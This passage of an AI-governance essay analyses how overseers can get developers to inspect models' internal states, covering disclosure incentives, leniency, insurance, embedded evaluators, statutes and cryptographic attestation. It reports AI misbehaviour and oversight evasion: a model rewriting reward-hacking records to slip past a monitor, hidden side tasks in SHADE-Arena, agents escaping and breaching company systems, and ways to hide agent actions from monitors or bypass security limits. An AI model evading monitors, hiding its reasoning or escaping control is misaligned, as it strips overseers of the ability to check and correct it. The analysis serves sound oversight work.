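Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring firms to publish what they find makes them look less. Suppose each unit of harm that customers expect reduces a developer's profit by one unit. When half of the developers look and disclosure is voluntary, customers expect about 59 units of harm from a developer that hasn't looked. A developer that looks can publish good news and withhold bad news, so customers expect only about 41 units on average, and looking is worth about 17 units of profit. If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, customers expect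 50 units on average whether it looks or not, so looking is worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, firms that must publish still gain something from looking, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn, but they gain less than under voluntary disclosure.

Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society if the extra good news that firms reveal is worth more than the bad news they hide. That condition is harder to meet for dangerous models. Learning that a model is safer than average may help a customer choose it, but a release rule exists to catch the rare bad reading, which developers would hide.

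Making inspection visible, for instance through an outside audit, would restore unravelling among developers that inspect. But if everyone can see who inspected, inspecting exposes developers as much as a duty to publish would, and they have the same reason to avoid it. Visibility helps more if developers already suspect which of their models have faults because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, outsiders would then treat a decision not to inspect as a bad sign. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts what developers leave unsaid among the signals they send, and asks of any signal how hard it would be to send without doing what it suggests. By that test, a developer's own statement that it inspects its models carries less weight than an audit, because it is very easy to make without inspecting anything.

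### Making it worthwhile to look

Suppose a released fault would cost the public 1,000, but the developer expects to pay only 70 for it. With the other numbers as before, not looking costs the developer an average of 3.5 and looking costs 6, so it doesn't look. An inspection would save the public an average of 50. The overseer has to close a gap of 2.5, and it could do so in several ways:

| Remedy | Smallest measure that makes the developer look |
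|---|---|
| Mandatory inspection, with the overseer checking one developer in five | A fine of 12.5 for skipping the inspection |
| Leniency for a developer that reports a fault | A cut in the cost of shelving from 100 to 50 |
| Extra liability for faults in models that nobody inspected | 50 more for each fault |
| Insurance discount for inspecting | A discount of 6 for a fully insured developer, though the insurer would save only 3.5 |

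Mandatory inspection seems to take the overseer the least work, since it only has to check that an inspection took place. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government that could perfectly control how much firms investigate should also make them disclose the results, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer, and don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A developer could likewise comply by running the required probe only in a setting where the model behaves well, as the cloud-provider model did with free customers.

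### Leniency and its limits

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the standard case for leniency. Suppose an authority examines 20% of firms and imposes a penalty of 500 on any it catches in a violation. A violator then expects to pay 100. If the authority instead charges violators who report themselves 100, or slightly less, they will report, and the violation is no more attractive than before. If 300 of 1,000 firms commit it, the authority needs to examine only 20% of the other 700, which saves 60 examinations. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a penalty of 500.

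This scheme assumes that firms already know what they have done. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of a hidden fault and must pay 1 to find out. If it doesn't look, it expects to pay 5% of the penalty of 100, or 5. If it looks and reports, it pays 1 plus 5% of the charge for reporting, so it will look only if that charge is 80 or less. The overseer therefore has to give up at least a fifth of the penalty to get the information. The developer then has less reason to prevent faults during training, since each one costs it at most 80 instead of 100.

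In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) argue that a firm needs one incentive to test for violations and another to correct them. They report the common view that firms audit themselves too little because they fear that others will use the findings against them. After showing that conventional remedies are inadequate, they propose making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated. The extra liability in the table likewise falls on a developer that didn't look and spares one that looked carefully but missed something. The overseer still has to judge effort, or developers will run a cursory test that finds nothing. A minimum catch rate for the tool would prevent the crudest version of this.

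US environmental regulators had to deal with this fear in the 1990s, when some firms that found and corrected their own violations received large fines for problems the authorities might never have detected. In the best-known case, Colorado fined the brewer Coors over emissions that the company's own study had uncovered. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) reports that several states then created a privilege that kept documents from regular self-audits out of evidence and pretrial disclosure. Others proposed immunity for firms that voluntarily reported and corrected violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a policy on incentives for self-policing in 1995 and revised it in 2000.

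A full privilege would work badly for an internal-state rule, because the overseer needs the reading to apply the rule. A narrower one might work. It would let the overseer use a reading to stop a release but prevent anyone from using it to prove negligence in a later lawsuit over another model. That would give developers less reason to avoid inspecting their models. It would also take evidence away from people that developers had harmed, so the privilege should probably cover only readings that developers reported promptly.

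The developer also has to believe the promise of leniency. The agency's policy was a guideline for officials on how to use their discretion, which is weaker than a law. Once a developer has reported a fault, the overseer may prefer a harsher response, particularly if the public is angry. In the example, leniency works if it cuts the cost of shelving to 50. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the overseer will break the promise and impose the full 100, its expected cost is 75, so it doesn't inspect the model.

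How lenient the authority must be also depends on how often it inspects. If it examined only 10% of firms instead of 20%, the expected penalty for a fault would fall to 50, and a developer would inspect its own model only if the charge for reporting was 30 or less. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that self-auditing saves enforcement costs, because the authority has to keep inspecting firms that report nothing.

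### Models that are hard to read

A developer that has to inspect its models can still choose how readable to make them. Suppose it can build a model that works equally well but in which the tool finds nothing, perhaps because the model reasons without writing its reasoning down. With mandatory inspection and an expected liability of 70, a readable model costs the developer 6 on average. An unreadable one costs 4.5, made up of 1 for the inspection and 3.5 in liability. The developer therefore saves money by building the unreadable model, and it still complies with the rule even though the overseer learns nothing from the inspection.

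A charge of 1.5 on each unreadable model would remove its advantage to the developer, as would an extra liability of 30 for each fault in such a model. Reducing the cost of shelving to 70 would also work, because the developer would have less to fear from a readable model. If the unreadable design also performed better, the penalty or cost reduction would have to be larger, and the public might lose a useful model. The overseer would also need to test readability, perhaps by training a known hidden goal into a copy of each model and measuring how often the tool finds it.

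*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats companies and public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions as agents of the public, with interests of their own. These agents may keep a system opaque, saying that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let people game it, and sometimes that is true. But the same claims can hide bias, inefficiency or neglect, so Cofone and Strandburg don't want the decision about secrecy left to the company.

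They propose first disclosing how often the system errs, in which direction and for which groups, since this gives away very little. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to justify its secrecy. Disclosure could happen in stages and differ by audience, so a regulator might see material that competitors would not. A company can describe the training data and the main design choices even for systems that nobody can fully explain.

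This burden of proof would carry over well to internal-state rules. A developer that claims it can't make a model readable would have to show why, instead of leaving the overseer to prove that it could. The trigger is less suitable, because error rates can reveal a hiring tool that rejects too many women but may look ordinary for a model that hides its aims during evaluation. For such models, poor readability alone would have to trigger the presumption.

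### What insurers can add

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to inspect its models. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors paid damages from their own pockets. An insured developer may also prefer not to know which kind of risk it poses. Suppose its system is equally likely to be safe, with expected costs of 2, or dangerous, with expected costs of 10. A developer that hasn't inspected the system can insure for 6. One that has can take precautions if the system is dangerous, which reduces the total cost in that case to 9 and the average cost to 5.5. But it has an even chance of paying 9, and a cautious developer may prefer to pay 6 for certain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk and show that it can give information a negative value for the firm under both strict liability and negligence.

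An insurer can counter this by making inspection a condition of cover. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki design such a contract for classifiers, such as a system that sorts mammograms by whether they show signs of cancer. A missed cancer can lead to a payment of about $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. A provider that sets its threshold to maximize overall accuracy gives both errors equal weight. In their case study, this creates up to four times the risk of extreme losses found at the threshold that best limits them, so the contract requires the safer threshold. Badly calibrated firms gain most from this requirement, though some firms that already partly comply can lose. Spending on interpretability also lowers the premium in their model, because it helps human supervisors catch errors.

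An insurer could require a probe inspection in the same way, but with much greater uncertainty. The contract depends on estimates of what each error costs and on the insurer being able to observe and enforce the threshold. Malpractice insurers can work from past claims, but no comparable record exists for frontier models with hidden goals. The insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most 100 for each fault, an inspection that prevents every fault saves the insurer an average of 5. The insurer therefore won't offer the discount of 6 that a fully insured developer would need, even though each fault would cost the public 1,000.

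## Binding the promise and checking that it was kept

A developer that adopts an internal-state rule usually promises to act on a bad reading and to keep readings out of training. The second promise is harder to check, because a breach may be only one line in the code that computes rewards. The table compares mechanisms that could bind a developer to either promise.

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | How a breach would show | Reaches model internals? | Enforceable? |
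|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders that cannot receive readings | The training system | The developer's engineers | Tests of the reward code, or logs | Yes | Only by the developer |
| Tools left unused in training | Staff decisions | The developer | Unused tools find faults that the others miss | Yes | Only by the developer |
| Published policy | Stated conduct | The developer, by revising it | Someone compares the policy with events | If the text covers them | Only where a law backs it |
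| Tool held by an outsider | Access to the tool | The outsider, or a developer that stops submitting models | A release without a result from the outsider | Yes | By contract |
| Evaluators inside the company | What the company can hide | The developer, when the agreement ends | The evaluators' report | Sometimes | By contract |
| Statute | The company | Legislators | Investigations, incident reports, whistleblowers | Possibly in the EU, not in California | Yes |
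| Cryptographic or hardware proof | The record of a test | Anyone who can defeat the cryptography or the chip | The proof is missing or fails | If the test reads them | It shows a breach but does not penalize it |

### The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic aims not to train its models against any monitor that reads their reasoning or activations. In April 2026, it disclosed that it had partly failed to meet this aim with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes the failure to a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In each episode, the model attempts a task and the reward code scores the attempt. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.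 In some cases, a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response, produced the score, so Mythos Preview could have lost reward for reasoning that looked bad.

Anthropic says it identified errors in its training and monitoring while developing Mythos Preview. By then, this error had also affected two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also acknowledges that it deliberately made an exception to its practice by training on some transcripts from earlier models that had been selected by filters that could read the chain of thought.

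Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the report it published with the model. Before that, graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. A report on that model's risks described the miscommunication, which METR helped clear up.

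Anthropic does not know how much the 8% exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, when the model wrote long chains of thought, it completed its hidden side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Greater capability, rather than the exposure, might explain this increase. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not worsen its answers, which suggests that it was not using a private code there.

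Anthropic concluded that its errors posed no significant risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure but was much more critical of the process. It argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first technical error, and estimated that a reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely much on the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks the models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers affects both.

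In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had seen the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed about the same.

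The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery had caused him. His remaining concern was about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a hidden goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the average monitorability score stayed the same. An outsider would need to know how much training took place to judge whether such weak pressure matters, but that information is commercially sensitive. The reviewer finds OpenAI's account reasonable for a reader who trusts the company, but unconvincing for one who suspects it of reporting facts selectively.

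### How many episodes an auditor has to read

An outside auditor could have found the larger exposures by reading fairly few episodes. If a fraction *f* of episodes is affected and the auditor reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 8% of episodes are affected, reading 36 gives a 95% chance. Redwood Research suggested reading 100.

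| Share of episodes affected | Case | Episodes for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 100 episodes reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 199 | 78% |
| 0.1% | Hypothetical | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error | 29,956 | 1% |

At five minutes each, checking 36 episodes would take three hours and checking 3,000 would take 250 hours. A clean sample of 36 supports only a weak claim, since an exposure rate just under 8% could have gone undetected. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every affected episode. An auditor who overlooked half of them would need to check 74 episodes instead of 36.

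Auditors can do better than sampling at random. If a fault in the code for one group of tasks affects every task in that group, checking one episode from each group will reveal it, however small the group. The first Opus 4.6 error occurred mostly near the end of training, so auditors should take a separate sample from that stage. They can also test the reward code directly. Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the score changes. A computer can run this test on many thousands of episodes, though some graders' scores vary a little from run to run, which could hide a small effect.

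None of this works if a developer that deliberately broke its promise can remove the affected episodes before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor has to sample from a complete record that the developer cannot edit.

### When a slightly unreliable check undermines a promise

Even an honest audit makes some mistakes, and in theory a small error rate can make a commitment worthless. Kyle Bagwell proved this in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) for a game in which the second player sees the first player's move with slight error.

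To apply his argument here, suppose a developer decides whether to train on its readings, and an overseer then decides whether to rely on them. Training on the readings is worth 1 to the developer, and having the overseer rely on them is worth 2. The overseer wants to rely on them only if the developer did not train on them. If the overseer can see exactly what the developer did, the developer keeps its promise, because it gets 2 instead of 1. If the overseer sees nothing, the developer gains 1 by training on the readings whatever the overseer does. The overseer expects this and ignores the readings, so the developer ends up with 1.

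Now suppose that an audit reports the truth 99% of the time. An overseer who was certain that the developer had kept its promise would treat a report of a breach as the auditor's mistake and keep relying on the readings. A developer that foresaw this would break the promise and get 3. The overseer therefore can't reasonably be certain. Bagwell showed that if neither side ever acts at random, the outcome is the same as with no audit, however small the chance of error.

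Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding random behaviour. The example also has an equilibrium in which the developer breaks its promise 1% of the time. A reported breach is then equally likely to be real or a mistake, and the overseer still relies on the readings after 49% of such reports. The developer gets about 1.99 on average, almost as much as with a perfect audit. In a third, much worse equilibrium, the developer breaks its promise 99% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that an equilibrium close to the perfect-audit outcome exists when the error is small, and gave a theory of why players would choose it.

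The overseer can dismiss a bad audit as an error. A rule-writer could prevent this by requiring the overseer to stop relying on the readings after any reported breach. The developer would then get 1.98 by keeping its promise and 1.02 by breaking it. In this example, the rule would work with any error rate below 25%, but at the 1% rate, one honest developer in a hundred would lose the overseer's trust. The problem is also smaller if the overseer thinks that some developers will break the promise whatever happens. If 5% of them do and the rest keep it, a reported breach is real 84% of the time, and the overseer has good reason to act on it. After the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, few overseers would assume that every developer keeps readings out of its rewards.

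### Keeping readings away from the graders

The most direct way to bind the promise is to build a training system that never passes readings of the model's internals to whatever computes the reward. The reason, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), is that reasoning that nobody grades, like a model's activations, may contain things that training penalizes in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

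OpenAI included this separation in guidelines it published on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. These measures would prevent accidental exposure and preserve evidence of a deliberate breach. But OpenAI controls both the system and the records, and outsiders would need its permission to inspect them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes them as its current thinking, which it plans to codify in a later framework.

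A rule on internal states should apply the same separation to probes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes on the model's activations form the first layer. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached the company's systems. Monitoring during training is useful for stopping an attack, but it also means that OpenAI produces probe readings in the same runs in which it rewards the model, so a small mistake in the code could turn the readings into rewards.

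Developers can also keep some tools out of training. Anthropic reserves its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as a final test. When an audit or monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to try out fixes. The training data comes from a source separate from both. If a fix only taught the model to pass the separate evaluation, the final test should still show the problem. The separation is incomplete because Anthropic learns from the final test which problems to fix.

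Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that the main component of Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to detect the hacking. With one rewrite each, none of the tested hacks fell below the level at which Anthropic would treat them as a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it does not train against the monitor. Its confidence in the monitor therefore depends on keeping its promise not to do so.

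A developer could bind itself more firmly by letting an outsider hold the inspection tool and run it only on finished models, since the developer could not train on readings it never received. But probes are fairly easy to build, so the developer might make a similar one and train against that. It would also learn something from even a pass or fail result. If each misaligned model independently had a 10% chance of passing, a developer that submitted 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The outsider should publish the number of submissions along with the result.

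An outside tool does not provide this protection automatically. At OpenAI, for example, Goodfire will use its own interpretability platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. That may make the models safer, but someone would still need a different tool for the final check.

### What published policies leave open

Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its published policy if the policy is specific enough. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, "all else equal", to avoid training chains of thought to look nice. It adds that other considerations may override this, for example if training on the reasoning turns out to improve safety. A company could therefore train on its models' reasoning and still claim to have followed the advice. The Forum also declines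 to recommend that developers publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push them to tidy up the reasoning. This precaution is reasonable, but without publication, outside checks depend on private access.

The Forum gives similarly qualified advice on model design, preferring designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability tools can provide as much insight. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has since changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before producing each piece of reasoning text. This seems to make them more capable and may make their reasoning harder to follow. The change does not clearly breach a policy with an "all else equal" clause. A promise to keep readings out of training would not cover it, although the overseer could lose as much information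 as if that promise were broken.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive and president suggested a firmer limit, under which developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A shared rule like this would be easier to keep, because a cautious developer would no longer fall behind its rivals.

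The proposal does not yet bind anyone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published its models' results, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could settle how to measure capability, but companies would still need a reason to obey it.

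OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company checks monitorability during training and before deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This separates the decision somewhat from the staff who want to launch, but the company can still change the procedure. Because the extra review is optional, outsiders also can't tell whether a particular model received it.

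### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can check promises that outsiders can't. OpenAI tried a version of employee-level access in the summer of 2026, before it and Anthropic pledged such access in September. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and a way for coding agents to bypass security limits and use a person's full permissions.

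Two people with inside access found serious flaws in three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are better in some respects. thezvi quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking Apollo Research to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said. Apollo will also have access to selected training data and records of training interventions, and will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards. This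 comes close to checking the promise about readings. METR will see checkpoints, episodes and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and these could also reveal a breach.

But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could still find an exposed grader by chance, but if they report none, they might not have looked. A future agreement should list this check and let the evaluator choose which episodes to examine. For an internal-state rule, it should also give the evaluator access to the probe readings and the reward code, to check whether the readings feed into the reward.

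Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they talk to. It also reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, who took part, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Having people read small random samples themselves would be a useful check on such analysis.

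Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Korbak, says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an employee who knows about a breach might keep quiet, because the boundary between helping an evaluator and leaking information is unclear.

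The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six technology companies in September, adds political pressure. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. How much of a model auditors can inspect under the accord depends on their agreement with each company.

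### What the law can compel

A company cannot exempt itself from a statute as it can from its own policy. California's SB-53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters when only insiders could see a breach.

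The act could make a developer's promise about a model's weights or activations enforceable, though it does not give the state a right to inspect them. If a developer promised in its framework to keep readings out of training, breaking that promise could violate the law. Much would depend on the framework's wording and scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, covers the company's released models. It covers internally used models in only some cases, and only for the risk that they might get around oversight.

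The penalty may also be too small. In the earlier release example, even a developer certain to be penalized would follow the rule only if the penalty exceeded $30 million. A single fine of $1 million would not be enough, and the chance that nobody discovers the breach weakens it further. A wider lawsuit could cost more. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That case followed incidents that outsiders could see, which are much easier to bring to court than a hidden change in training.

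The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, and has been able to use them since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate serious risks that affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but this wording seems broad enough to include them. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

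These powers could enforce an internal-state rule, but the act does not contain one. No provision blocks a release because of a particular probe reading or forbids developers to train on readings. To act on a reading, the Commission would have to connect it to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and decide to use its powers.

### Proving that a test was run

Attestation lets a developer prove that a stated test was run on a stated model without giving the verifier the model. The developer computes a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. The verifier hashes the test, including the questions, the probe and the threshold. A computer then runs the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a chip designed to keep its contents hidden from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement containing both hashes and the result. Anyone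 with the chip maker's public key can check the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for this purpose in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. The same method could support a probe, which adds only a small calculation on the activations. An overseer could then rely on a white-box reading without holding the weights.

Cryptography can replace the trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show, without revealing the weights, that it performed a calculation correctly. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If each of 1,000 test conversations needed one 15-minute proof, a single machine would take about 250 hours. Frontier models are much larger, so enclaves are the more practical choice for now.

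Either kind of proof applies only to the model with the stated hash. The developer could test one model and release another, so the release system would have to produce a matching hash. The proof also does not show that the developer kept the test out of training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of this problem. In its method, the developer gives the verifier a record of the data, code and intermediate versions of the model, and the verifier repeats selected stretches of training to check whether they lead from one version to the next. In principle, such a record could show that the reward code never received a reading. However, the experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and reinforcement learning is harder to repeat exactly.

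Hashes can bind the overseer as well. Before training begins, the overseer could publish a single hash of its probe, its threshold and a long random number, which would prevent anyone from finding the probe and threshold by hashing guesses. It would reveal all three after the test. The developer could not train against a probe it had never seen, and the overseer could not adjust the threshold after learning which model had failed. The overseer would need a new probe for the next model, because the developer would then know the old one.

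Enclaves are least secure when the developer owns the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server to extract the keys enclaves use to sign such statements. A developer could use those keys to forge a clean result. The test should therefore run on hardware that neither the developer nor the overseer can open alone.
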